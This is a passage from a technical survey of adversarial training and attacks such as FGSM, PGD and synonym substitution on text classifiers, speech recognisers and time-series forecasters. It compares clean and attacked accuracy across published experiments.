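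Accuracy improved most on rare words. In French, accuracy on words that occurred one to ten times in training rose from 94.05% to 94.88%. Accuracy on words that never occurred in training did not improve consistently, and in English it fell from 92.25% to 92.01%. Yasunaga and colleagues also applied the method to finding names of people, places and organisations, and the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) rose from 91.22 to 91.56.

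Sato and colleagues found a larger benefit in detecting grammatical errors with a bidirectional LSTM. Its score, which weights avoiding false alarms more heavily than catching every error, rose from 39.21 to 42.28 with adversarial training and to 39.90 with random noise.

These experiments involve only recurrent networks. But in 2017, Yi Wu, David Bamman and Stuart Russell applied adversarial training to both convolutional and recurrent networks for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a text are related. *Adversarial Learning for Supervised and Semi-supervised Relation Extraction in Biomedical Literature* (2020) notes that they perturbed only the word vectors.

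*Denoising Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction via Instance-Level Adversarial Training* (2018) compares adversarial training with other methods on two convolutional and two recurrent networks. It describes perturbing the vector for a whole sentence rather than the vectors for single words. Adversarial training improved all four networks over a standard method that gives more weight to the more reliable sentences, so the gain on clean text is not limited to recurrent networks. However, the labels in this task come from automatic matching against a database and are often wrong, so part of the gain may come from resistance to bad labels.

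### Replacing real words

An attacker who can edit a text but not its word vectors can still replace words with synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word, taken from a set of word vectors that keeps words of opposite meaning far apart. They used a language model to filter out substitutes that made the text much less natural. Under these rules, the median IMDB review has 10³¹ possible versions. Changing "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" flipped one classifier's prediction.

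Nobody can try all these versions, so researchers search for one that fools the classifier. Two attacks do this without gradients. The genetic attack keeps 60 altered copies of a review, which it changes and combines over 40 rounds. PWWS estimates how much each word matters to the classifier and replaces words in order of importance.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) used both attacks on 1,000 IMDB test reviews to compare a bidirectional LSTM with a convolutional network after several kinds of training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

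| Training | LSTM, clean | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | Convolutional, clean | Convolutional, genetic | Convolutional, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Perturbed word vectors | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| One gradient, real substitutes | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Interval bounds | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
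| Ten gradient steps among substitutes | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

The second row shows an adaptation of Miyato and colleagues' method. It raised the LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 1.0% to 20.1%, but the attack still succeeded on most reviews. The convolutional network gained more, reaching 46.2% under PWWS. In similar experiments by Jia and colleagues, an LSTM trained on four randomly altered copies of each review scored 33.0% under the genetic attack, so even random synonyms protected better than perturbed word vectors.

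The clean accuracy of the LSTM fell by 3.9 points, whereas Miyato and colleagues had seen it rise. The experiments differed in that Dong and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy under attack, limited the perturbation of each word separately and added a penalty on changes in the output. They also found that the method worked best when the word vectors were not updated during training. Their result shows that the method is a weak defence, but it does not contradict the gains Miyato and colleagues found on clean text.

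#### Training on real substitutes

The third row of the table uses an attack closer to FGSM. It uses a single gradient to estimate how much each allowed substitute would raise the loss, then inserts the actual word. Training on this attack raised the LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack to 72.5%, which suggests that the choice of permitted changes matters more than the number of gradient steps. The convolutional network scored 74.1% against PWWS but only 51.2% against the genetic attack, so testing with PWWS alone would have made it look much more robust than it was.

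Dong and colleagues trained against an attack that takes ten gradient steps. It replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors of the word and its substitutes. The softmax function computes the weights from adjustable scores. For three vectors with scores of 2.08, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The attack changes only the scores, so the average always stays in the permitted region and the attack doesn't need the projection that PGD uses.

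An average of several word vectors is usually not the vector of any word, so the attack includes a penalty that favours putting nearly all the weight on one substitute. Removing this penalty lowered the convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS from 75.7% to 61.6%. The training loss is the ordinary loss on the clean text plus a penalty on the divergence between the clean and attacked outputs, much as in TRADES for images.

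The LSTM trained this way kept 79.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and 77.1% under PWWS, but lost 6.0 points of clean accuracy. The convolutional network lost 5.5 points and was about equally robust. Text classifiers therefore also lost clean accuracy, as image classifiers do, once they were trained against real word substitutions. Training took about two hours for the LSTM and one and a half for the convolutional network on one older graphics card.

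Much of the protection comes from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues copied the vectors from their robust model into a new LSTM, kept them fixed and trained the rest of the network normally. This LSTM scored 73.4% under the genetic attack and 84.1% on clean reviews. With standard pretrained vectors, also kept fixed, the scores were 7.9% under attack and 88.5% on clean reviews.

#### Guaranteed accuracy

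Accuracy under the genetic attack or PWWS is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Jia and colleagues also computed a lower limit with interval bounds. Their method calculates a minimum and maximum for each value in the network, from the word vectors to the output, under any permitted substitutions. If the correct class scores highest even in the worst case these bounds allow, no combination of those substitutions can cause a misclassification. Training lowers the loss in this worst case, without searching for attacks.

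An LSTM makes these intervals wide because its gates multiply uncertain numbers. If a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the value passing through it lies between −1 and 2, the product can be anywhere from −0.6 to 1.2. The next step takes this interval as input, so the uncertainty can grow over hundreds of words. Jia and colleagues could guarantee correct answers on 63.0% of the test reviews for the LSTM and 74.2% for the convolutional network. Each figure is within two points of the model's accuracy under the genetic attack, so a stronger attack could lower that accuracy by at most two points.

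In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the LSTM lost 11.7 points of clean accuracy, more than it lost with gradient-based training. Jia and colleagues found that their robust convolutional network reached 86% accuracy on its training reviews, less than the 89% that a normally trained network reached on new reviews. Making the network wider or deeper did not help.

Earlier researchers had ruled out adversarial training because searching for substitute words at every update would have been too slow. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) uses a gradient-based attack that picks synonyms about 20 times faster than the fastest previous text attack, which makes it practical to generate substitutions during training.

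The table's figures for gradient-based training also depend on the list of substitutes. Dong and colleagues trained and attacked their networks with the same list, so an attacker who uses other synonyms, misspells words or adds a sentence might do better.

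## Speech recognisers trained on FGSM and PGD examples

A speech recording is a list of continuous numbers, so FGSM and PGD can change it directly, as they change the pixels of an image. The recogniser's output is a sentence, and one error can cause errors in the words that follow. FGSM training has often improved recognition of noisy speech and sometimes of clean speech, while PGD training has usually raised the error on clean speech.

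### The loss over a whole sentence

FGSM needs one loss for the entire transcript. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes two common types of recogniser, each with its own loss.

In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives a probability to every letter and to a blank symbol in each short slice of the recording. To turn a row of symbols, one per slice, into text, CTC merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. The probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all rows that produce it, and the loss is the negative log of that sum. In a made-up recording of three slices, the network gives the letter "a" 60% and the blank 40% in every slice. Six rows produce the transcript "a", because the letter can fill all three slices, the first two,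 the last two or any single one. Their probabilities add up to 0.216 + 2 · 0.144 + 3 · 0.096 = 0.792, so the loss is −log 0.792, or about 0.23.

An attention-based recogniser writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it weighs some parts of the recording more heavily than others. It also takes in the tokens it has already written. Its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all the tokens, and FGSM becomes

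X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇_X Σ J(X, yₗ))

where X is the table of audio features and J(X, yₗ) the loss for the token yₗ. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2019) used this version in *Adversarial regularization for attention based end-to-end robust speech recognition*.

Kürzinger and colleagues suspected that a sum over the whole sentence spreads the attack too thinly, so they attacked short runs of words. Before adding up the gradients of several runs, they divided each by the sum of its absolute values so that no run would dominate. Under this attack, the recogniser transcribed a computer voice saying "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled peppers" as "huter reperber picked a pick of piggle pebpers".

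Their recogniser has both a CTC and an attention output, so they also averaged the perturbations from the two losses. On the full tongue twister, this combined attack gave a character error rate (CER, like WER but for characters) of 34.8%, against 54.3% for the attention loss alone. The combined attack was probably weaker because each perturbation moves every feature value by +ε or −ε, so the average moves a value by the full ε where the two agree and leaves it unchanged where they disagree.

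The adversarial examples were computed with the recogniser's own transcript as the target to avoid label leaking. That transcript is usually close enough to the correct one to give a useful gradient.

### A recurrent recogniser for TED talks

Kürzinger and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM with an attention decoder on more than 200 hours of TED talks. They used only clean speech for the first five epochs. In the next five, they added an FGSM version of a training batch with a probability of 5%, and drew ε at random between 0 and 0.3. The table gives WER in percent. Every network used the same decoding, without a separate language model. The noise is white, and lower decibel values mean louder noise.

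| Training | Weights | Clean | FGSM | Noise, 30 dB | Noise, 5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 million | 18.6 | 89.9 | 21.3 | 68.3 |
| FGSM, attention loss | 14 million | 16.9 | 56.8 | 18.9 | 65.0 |
| FGSM, attention and CTC losses | 14 million | 16.5 | 58.6 | 18.7 | 65.8 |

FGSM training seems to have lowered WER by 2.1 points on clean speech and by 31.3 points on attacked speech. But the ordinary network was a published model with four encoder layers of 1,024 units, while the FGSM-trained networks had two layers of 512. Kürzinger and colleagues do not report a small network with ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the change in size. A smaller network may overfit less on 200 hours of speech. The gains under white noise, 2.6 and 2.5 points, were hardly larger than the gain on clean speech, as one would expect if the small network were just a better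 recogniser.

The gain under attack is too large to dismiss easily, although it is surprising that FGSM examples in about one batch in twenty could produce it. The trained networks still got more than half of the words wrong, and the attack took only one step. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), moving in the FGSM direction towards a phrase chosen by the attacker lowered the CTC loss quickly at first and then stopped helping, whereas iterated attacks reached the phrase. One step was enough to cause errors, but iterated attacks caused them with less distortion. An iterated attack would probably have raised the 58.6% figure.

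### FGSM training for noisy speech

Much of the early work used FGSM to prepare recognisers for ordinary noise, not for attacks. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained a network with two convolutional layers and four fully connected ones. It takes in 11 neighbouring slices of audio features and classifies the speech sound in the middle one, so FGSM works as it does for an image classifier. A separate decoder turns the sounds into words. They updated the weights twice per batch, once on the original features and once on their FGSM versions. They used the correct labels to generate the FGSM versions, but label leaking can't have inflated their results because they did not test on FGSM examples.

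The main test was Aurora-4, a set of read newspaper sentences with added noise, some recorded through a different microphone. The ordinary network had already been trained on noisy speech. The table gives word error rate (WER) in percent for ε = 0.3.

| Training | Clean | Noise | Other microphone | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.21 | 6.08 | 6.41 | 18.11 | 11.05 |
| FGSM | 3.51 | 5.84 | 5.79 | 14.75 | 9.49 |
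| Teacher–student | 2.86 | 5.49 | 5.25 | 15.80 | 9.70 |
| Teacher–student with FGSM | 3.08 | 5.42 | 4.89 | 13.09 | 8.50 |
| Teacher–student with random changes | 3.62 | 5.69 | 5.60 | 14.89 | 9.48 |

FGSM training lowered the average WER by 1.56 points but raised WER on clean speech by 0.30 points. Clean speech has little effect on the average because it makes up only 330 of the 4,620 test sentences. Most of the improvement came from the hardest recordings, which had both noise and a different microphone.

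Only teacher–student training has a control with random changes. In this method, one network trains on clean recordings and a second learns to match its outputs from noisy versions of the same recordings. Sun and colleagues replaced each FGSM sign with a random one, so every value still moved by 0.3. This lowered the average WER by only 0.22 points, while FGSM lowered it by 1.20. On clean speech, random changes raised WER by 0.76 points, compared with 0.22 for FGSM. The direction of the perturbation therefore accounts for most of the benefit, as it did for the MNIST networks and the text classifiers.

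On CHiME-4, which has speech recorded on a tablet in buses, cafés and streets, FGSM training lowered WER from 30.55% to 28.82% on real recordings and from 26.57% to 25.16% on simulated ones. The best ε was 0.1, a third of the best value for Aurora-4.

Adversarial training also improved the attention-based recogniser of 2019 on clean speech. Sun, Guo and colleagues trained this Listen, Attend and Spell model, which has a recurrent encoder and decoder, with FGSM and also with a penalty on changes in its output, the speech counterpart of virtual adversarial training. On AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, the character error rate (CER) fell by a relative 16.7% on clean speech and 18.4% on noisy speech. On the larger and more varied AISHELL-2, the reductions were only 7.0% to 12.2%. This smaller gain is typical of a regulariser, which usually helps less as the training data grow.

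*Robust Automatic Speech Recognition via WavAugment Guided Phoneme Adversarial Training* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a pretrained Transformer, which uses attention instead of recurrence, on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. The training perturbed the network's internal representation of speech sounds with a single gradient step. Word error rate (WER) on clean test recordings barely changed, from 3.34% to 3.32%. On eight other collections, including meetings and earnings calls, average WER fell from 36.47% to 35.18%, and to 32.58% when distorted copies of each recording were also used to guide the attack. An earlier method that perturbs the audio itself did worse, with 3.36% on the clean recordings and 36.24% on the other collections. The paper did not test any of these networks against an attacker.

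### PGD on recurrent and Conformer recognisers

Small perturbations can sharply raise the word error rate (WER) of an undefended recurrent recogniser. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) attacked the sound wave directly, with ε as the largest change to any audio sample. They used 100 LibriSpeech recordings and steered the output towards a random wrong sentence. DeepSpeech 2, which has convolutional and recurrent layers and a CTC loss, had a WER of 10.9% on clean speech. At ε = 0.001, its WER was 34.6% under FGSM and 46.4% under 7-step PGD. At ε = 0.01, it was 77.9% under FGSM and 97.5% under PGD.

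Their Transformer had a word error rate (WER) of 4.4% on clean speech and seemed to resist PGD better than FGSM. At ε = 0.01, its WER was 22.6% under PGD and 65.3% under FGSM. PGD is an iterated form of FGSM, so its weaker effect suggests gradient masking. The likely cause is label smoothing, a common training method that gives wrong outputs a small share of the target probability. Without label smoothing, the WER was 58.6% under PGD and 22.2% under FGSM.

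In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) compared FGSM and PGD training on a network much like DeepSpeech 2, with residual convolutional layers followed by bidirectional layers of gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They trained it on LibriSpeech for 25 epochs with a CTC loss and a very small perturbation budget of 0.00004. The table gives error in percent.

| Training | Clean, CER | Clean, WER | FGSM, WER | 20-step PGD, WER | 100-step PGD, WER |
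|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.3 | 28.8 | 48.7 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| FGSM | 10.9 | 33.7 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| PGD | 10.6 | 33.2 | 39.2 | 39.6 | 41.0 |
| mixPGD | 9.3 | 29.0 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

FGSM training protected the recogniser as well as PGD training did, even against a 100-step PGD attack. This matches the results on images, where single-step training works at small perturbation budgets but fails at larger ones.

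On clean speech, both methods raised WER by more than four points while slightly lowering CER. This can happen when there are fewer wrong letters but they fall in more words. Huq and colleagues used the simplest decoder, which picks the most likely letter at each moment. A language model might correct many of the words that have only one wrong letter, so WER may overstate the damage.

Their own method, mixPGD, trains on examples built to raise the sum of the CTC loss and a distance between the network's outputs on clean and altered speech. It did better under every attack and raised clean WER by only 0.2 points. When the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaced the method's usual distance, WER under 100-step PGD was 40.35%, no better than after plain FGSM training. The recogniser was weak to begin with, getting more than a quarter of the words wrong without any attack.

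Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) started from a stronger model, a Conformer, in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*. A Conformer combines attention with convolution and has no recurrent layers. Adversarial training from scratch had trouble converging, so they fine-tuned a network already trained on all 960 hours of LibriSpeech, using 7-step PGD examples with budgets between 0.0001 and 0.02. They also tested a denoiser, a convolutional network that cleans the audio before it reaches the recogniser. The defended systems add faint random noise to each recording, so the second row of the table is their baseline. The table gives WER in percent on 100 recordings.

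| System | Clean | 7-step PGD, ε = 0.001 | 7-step PGD, ε = 0.01 | 500-step PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.53 | 25.89 | 63.63 | 97.81 |
| Ordinary, random noise | 4.66 | 10.48 | 65.68 | 101.41 |
| PGD fine-tuning | 4.73 | 5.90 | 40.42 | 68.84 |
| PGD fine-tuning with denoiser | 5.22 | 5.22 | 12.19 | 62.36 |
| PGD fine-tuning of the denoiser only | 5.64 | 6.39 | 10.29 | 25.40 |

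PGD fine-tuning hardly changed WER on clean speech, and at ε = 0.001 it removed nearly all of the damage from the attack. Random noise alone removed more than half. At ε = 0.01, fine-tuning helped much more than noise against a 7-step attack, but increasing the attack to 500 steps raised WER from 40% to 69%, so seven steps were evidently too few to measure robustness. The networks with a denoiser were more robust but did worse on clean speech.

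Joshi and colleagues tried to make the recogniser output a particular wrong sentence. An attack that only raised the loss on the correct sentence might have caused more errors. At ε = 0.01, 500 attack steps brought the ordinary network's output fairly close to the attacker's sentence, with a word error rate (WER) of 40.7% measured against it. After PGD fine-tuning, this WER was 91.1%, so the attacker could still garble the transcript but could no longer control its content.

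### Large pretrained recognisers

Experiments from 2026 start from recognisers already trained on very large amounts of speech. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested adversarial training on Whisper-small, OpenAI's Transformer. WER on clean LibriSpeech recordings rose from 4.75% to 5.72%, while WER under PGD fell from 61.06% to 8.69%. The PGD comparison favours the adversarially trained network, because they built the examples on the original network, which therefore faced a white-box attack while the trained one faced only transferred examples. Under an iterated attack designed to transfer better, the adversarially trained network's WER was 30.29%. It rose to about 70% when they perturbed learned speech features and converted them back into sound.

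Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, studied the case where a company fine-tunes a public recogniser and keeps the result private, so an attacker has only the public version. They fine-tuned four recognisers on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Two were versions of Whisper. The other two, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, use convolutional layers to turn the sound wave into features for a Transformer. They trained against 10-step PGD and tested with a 50-step attack on the public recogniser. The test perturbation had about 1/500 of the energy of the speech and sounded like a faint hiss.

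The table gives WER in percent, averaged over the three languages. "Frozen PGD" means training on examples built against the fixed public recogniser, much as in ensemble adversarial training for images.

| Recogniser | Clean, ordinary | Clean, PGD | Clean, frozen PGD | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, PGD | Attacked, frozen PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 15.6 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 93.4 | 48.4 | 25.1 |
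| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 15.7 | 17.5 | not given | 83.4 | 43.4 | not given |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 18.3 | 24.0 | 21.5 | 100.4 | 41.4 | 30.9 |
| MMS-1B | 15.9 | 20.5 | 18.3 | 93.1 | 38.0 | 25.8 |

PGD training raised WER on clean speech in all 12 combinations of recogniser and language, by 0.3 to 6.6 points, and raised the average from 16.4% to 20.3%. Training on the frozen examples did less harm on clean speech and protected better against the attack used to build them. But that protection was narrow, and WER for Whisper-medium in Polish rose from 22.4% to 57.6% when the attacker trained a copy of the defended recogniser on other recordings and used the copy to generate examples.

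Nafez and colleagues therefore mixed frozen examples with others made using the gradients of both recognisers, and added a penalty that keeps the internal representation of attacked speech close to that of clean speech. After this training, Whisper-medium had a word error rate (WER) of 44.1% in Polish under the attack with a trained copy. Averaged over all recognisers and languages, WER was 18.9% on clean speech and 27.8% under the attack from the public recogniser.

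Changing the weight of the adversarial loss affected accuracy on clean speech more than robustness. Raising it from 4 to 6 times the weight of the clean loss increased Whisper-medium's WER on clean Polish speech from 12.0% to 13.2%, but WER under attack only from 24.2% to 24.8%.

The combined method also made the recognisers less sensitive to ordinary distortions. After phone-call compression, Whisper-medium had a WER of 15.6% in Polish, against 17.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, even though its clean WER was 2.4 points higher with the combined method. With other voices in the background, wav2vec 2.0 and MMS did better than with ordinary fine-tuning, while Whisper-medium did slightly worse (13.2% against 12.9%).

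## A recurrent and a convolutional wind-power forecaster under PGD

PGD training also raised the clean error of two wind-power forecasters, one recurrent and one convolutional. Heinrich and colleagues attacked both with the same settings, a perturbation budget of 0.15 on standardised wind speeds and 100 steps of 0.003. The steps could add up to twice the budget, and doubling the number of steps did not make the attack more successful. They used the same attack for adversarial training.

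The recurrent forecaster predicts the output of a single wind farm for the next eight hours. One LSTM layer with 32 units processes the farm's measured output over the past 12 hours. A second layer of the same size then takes the wind speed forecast for each coming hour and predicts the farm's output hour by hour. Heinrich and colleagues trained a separate network for each of ten Australian farms.

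The convolutional forecaster, a 34-layer ResNet, predicts the output of all onshore wind turbines in Germany. For each hour, it reads five maps of forecast wind speed, for that hour and the four before it. Each map is a grid of 100 × 85 points, 10 km apart. Heinrich and colleagues trained eight copies on different periods and tested each on three later months.

The table gives the average RMSE as a percentage of installed capacity. The noise column uses the most damaging of 100 random noise draws.

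| Forecaster and training | Clean | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 12.90 | 13.01 | 15.30 |
| LSTM, PGD | 13.24 | 13.29 | 14.99 |
| Convolutional, ordinary | 5.24 | 5.22 | 46.18 |
| Convolutional, PGD | 6.22 | 6.21 | 7.77 |

PGD training raised the LSTM's clean error by 0.34 points, about 3% of its original value, and lowered its error under attack by 0.31 points. If we weight the clean and attacked errors by the share of inputs of each kind, the training lowers the average error only when an attacker alters more than half of the inputs. For the convolutional network, PGD training raised clean error by 0.98 points, about 19%, but lowered error under attack by 38 points, so it lowers the average error once an attacker alters more than about one input in 40.

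The changes in clean error are smaller than the standard deviation across test sets, which was 1.2 to 1.5 points. Much of that spread must come from differences between farms and seasons. But Heinrich and colleagues do not report the change for each test set, so the LSTM's small loss of clean accuracy is uncertain.

Perturbations within the budget should never change a real turbine's output by more than 10% of rated power, so an attack could raise the error of a forecaster that followed the physics by at most about 10 points. PGD raised the LSTM's error by 2.4 points and the convolutional network's by 41, so the convolutional network had evidently learned something other than the relation between wind and power. After PGD training, the attack raised the convolutional network's error by only 1.6 points.

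### The robustness score

Heinrich and colleagues also summarised the damage from an attack in a score:

score = exp( 1 − RMSE under attack / RMSE on clean inputs )

The score is 1 if the attack does no damage and approaches 0 as the error grows. They cap it at 1 in case the attack improves the forecast. For the ordinary LSTM, 15.30 / 12.90 is 1.186, and exp(−0.186) is about 0.83. They report 0.79 because they scored each test sample and then averaged the scores. The ordinary convolutional network scored 0.05. After PGD training, the LSTM scored 0.84 and the convolutional network 0.82.

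The score doesn't reflect the loss of clean accuracy because it compares each network with its own clean error. The PGD-trained convolutional network scores 0.78 on its average errors, but only 0.62 when compared with the ordinary network's clean error of 5.24%. The same increase in error also gives a higher score to a network that was less accurate to begin with. With the same 2.4-point increase in error under PGD, the LSTM would have scored 0.63 if its clean error had been 5.24%.

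They combined this score with a second one for attacks that steer the forecast towards a chosen curve, such as steadily rising output. The second score falls as the forecast approaches the attacker's curve. The ordinary convolutional network had a combined score of at most 0.01 on the four curves tested. After training on attacks that only raised the error, it scored at least 0.69, so the protection carried over to attacks with a different aim. The ordinary LSTM already scored at least 0.86. In the example they show, its forecast did not closely follow the attacker's curve until the budget reached 3.0, or about 10 metres per second of wind speed.

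### Input size and recurrence

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the LSTM was more robust mainly because it has far fewer inputs. The attacker controlled only eight wind speeds for each eight-hour LSTM forecast, compared with 5 × 100 × 85 = 42,500 values for each hour of the convolutional one. This explanation fits the effect of input size on the linear classifier at the start, and it means the result is not good evidence that recurrent networks are naturally robust. Random noise, whose effects mostly cancel, did almost no damage to either network.

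The LSTM also reads 12 measurements of past output, which the attacker could not change. The convolutional network has a lower clean error partly because it predicts a national total, in which errors at individual farms tend to cancel. Heinrich and colleagues did not train an LSTM on the weather maps or a convolutional network on the short series, so their results do not distinguish the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

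Recurrent networks with larger inputs can be easy to fool, as the attacks on the partly recurrent DeepSpeech 2 showed. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a simple recurrent network that reads MNIST digits one row of pixels at a time. It classified 96% of clean digits correctly, but changes of at most 0.07 per pixel, less than a quarter of the usual MNIST budget, could make it misread digits.

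Recurrence can even amplify an attack. Suppose that a network's state is hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ and that the attacker adds ε to every input. After n steps, the state has changed by

ε · (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

The change never exceeds 2ε when a = 0.5, but reaches about 1,164ε after 50 steps when a = 1.1. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, studied a forecaster built from linear recurrences of this kind. They derived bounds on the error an attacker can cause, and found that instability and a larger state both make the forecaster more vulnerable.

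### Both architectures on the same series

A fairer comparison gives both kinds of network the same data. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, Mode and Hoque (2020) attacked a convolutional network, an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network that predicted a household's power use and Google's share price. The budget was 0.2, and iterative FGSM took 200 steps of 0.001. In *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), they trained the same three types of network to predict how long an aircraft engine would last before failing. The table gives the percentage rise in RMSE.

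| Data and attack | Convolutional | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power, FGSM | 19.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Household power, iterated FGSM | 25.9 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Share price, FGSM | 16.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| Share price, iterated FGSM | 35.2 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Aircraft engines, FGSM | 231 | 234 | 194 |

The convolutional network was somewhat more vulnerable than the recurrent networks on the power-use and share-price data, but on the engine data the LSTM did no better than the convolutional network. These gaps are much smaller than those between the two wind-power forecasters. Attacks also transferred between architectures: iterated adversarial examples built on the convolutional share-price network raised the GRU's error by 23.4%, compared with 28.9% for examples built on the GRU itself. Mode and Hoque did not try adversarial training.

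*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) compared two newer forecasters, the recurrent SegRNN and the convolutional TimesNet. Both read 96 past values of each variable and predict the next 96. The attacker may change each input value by up to 10%.

Forecasters read a series through a sliding window, so one hourly reading appears in up to 96 inputs. An attack that treats every input separately changes the same reading in contradictory ways, which nobody could do to a real record. Su and colleagues allowed only one change per reading. For the older attacks, they picked one of these changes at random. Their own attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading before changing it. The table gives the percentage rise in mean squared error (the square of RMSE).

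| Data | Network | FGSM | PGD | Su's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | SegRNN | 6.6 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Electricity transformers | TimesNet | 6.2 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Electricity consumption | SegRNN | 8.3 | 6.1 | 14.8 |
| Electricity consumption | TimesNet | 6.6 | 4.1 | 24.2 |
| Road traffic | SegRNN | 0.3 | −0.8 | 4.0 |
| Road traffic | TimesNet | 3.8 | 2.8 | 15.5 |

Under FGSM and PGD, neither network was consistently more robust. Under the strongest attack, the convolutional network did worse on all three datasets, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.9. This is the best evidence here that a recurrent forecaster can be more robust than a convolutional one under the same conditions, but it comes from one network of each kind, neither adversarially trained.

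*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) reports no such advantage on sequences of radar images. A network with convolutional layers followed by an LSTM did not differ significantly in robustness from two fully convolutional networks, and adversarial examples generated against the convolutional networks also fooled it.

### When PGD is weaker than FGSM

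PGD did less damage than FGSM in every row of Su's table, although it should normally do at least as much. The attack settings explain most of this. PGD began at a random point within the budget ε and took ten steps of 0.1ε each. If the gradient keeps the same sign, a value that starts at −0.4ε ends at +0.6ε, whereas FGSM moves it all the way to ε. Averaged over all starting points, PGD moves a value only 0.75ε in the harmful direction. The measured damage on the transformer data fits this well. Averaged over the four forecasters that Su and colleagues tested, PGD raised the error by 4.6% and FGSM by 6.1%, a ratio of 0.75.

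Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, had the same problem in a small comparison of seven recurrent and convolutional networks. On power consumption data, their LSTM's RMSE rose from 0.03 to 0.26 under FGSM, but only to 0.18 under PGD and 0.09 under iterated FGSM. They tuned the budget separately for each attack and network, so the attacks may not have had the same limits. They also trained all seven networks adversarially, which none of the other comparisons of networks on the same data did. But their test attacks were too unreliable to rank the networks, and the paper does not give clean errors after adversarial training.

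Even a well-tuned attack on the loss may miss weaknesses specific to recurrent networks. *RNN-Test* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) attacks the hidden states instead. At a chosen time step, it raises the previous state and the memory cell while lowering the current state, which normally rises with the other two. On a DeepSpeech recogniser, it produced a 17.29% higher word error rate than an FGSM-based attack.

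Anand and Pappas found that gradient-free attacks caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size. In their setting, the attacker has no fixed budget but must avoid setting off a detector that looks for suspicious readings. They trained the forecaster on clean data, then fine-tuned it on attacked inputs with the correct targets. This lowered the mean absolute error under attack by up to 10%, a modest gain like that of Heinrich's LSTM.

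### Adversarial training on other signals

Convolutional networks for other kinds of signals mostly lose clean accuracy under adversarial training, as image classifiers do. *SafeAMC* (2021) tested two of them, one a ResNet, on recognising how a radio signal encodes its data. In every case, adversarial training made them more robust but less accurate on unaltered signals. Training on stronger perturbations did not reliably add robustness. *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) cites similar losses for networks that interpret brain waves.

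*Robust DDoS-Attack Classification with 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods* (2025) detects floods of malicious internet traffic by turning the traffic into short sequences of images and classifying them with convolutions over space and time. Adversarial training lowered the network's clean accuracy only slightly, from 100% to 99%, and raised its accuracy from 55% to 93% under FGSM and from 55% to 99% under PGD. The trained network again withstood PGD better than FGSM, so the 99% may overstate its robustness. The task is also easy on clean data, because a flood soon fills the images with activity.

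Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports an exception. It trained an LSTM with attention to predict whether share prices will rise or fall, and adversarial training improved both the network's robustness and its predictions on new data. The training was meant to imitate the random movement of prices so that the network would not fit the noise in past data.

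## Why clean accuracy falls in some cases and rises in others

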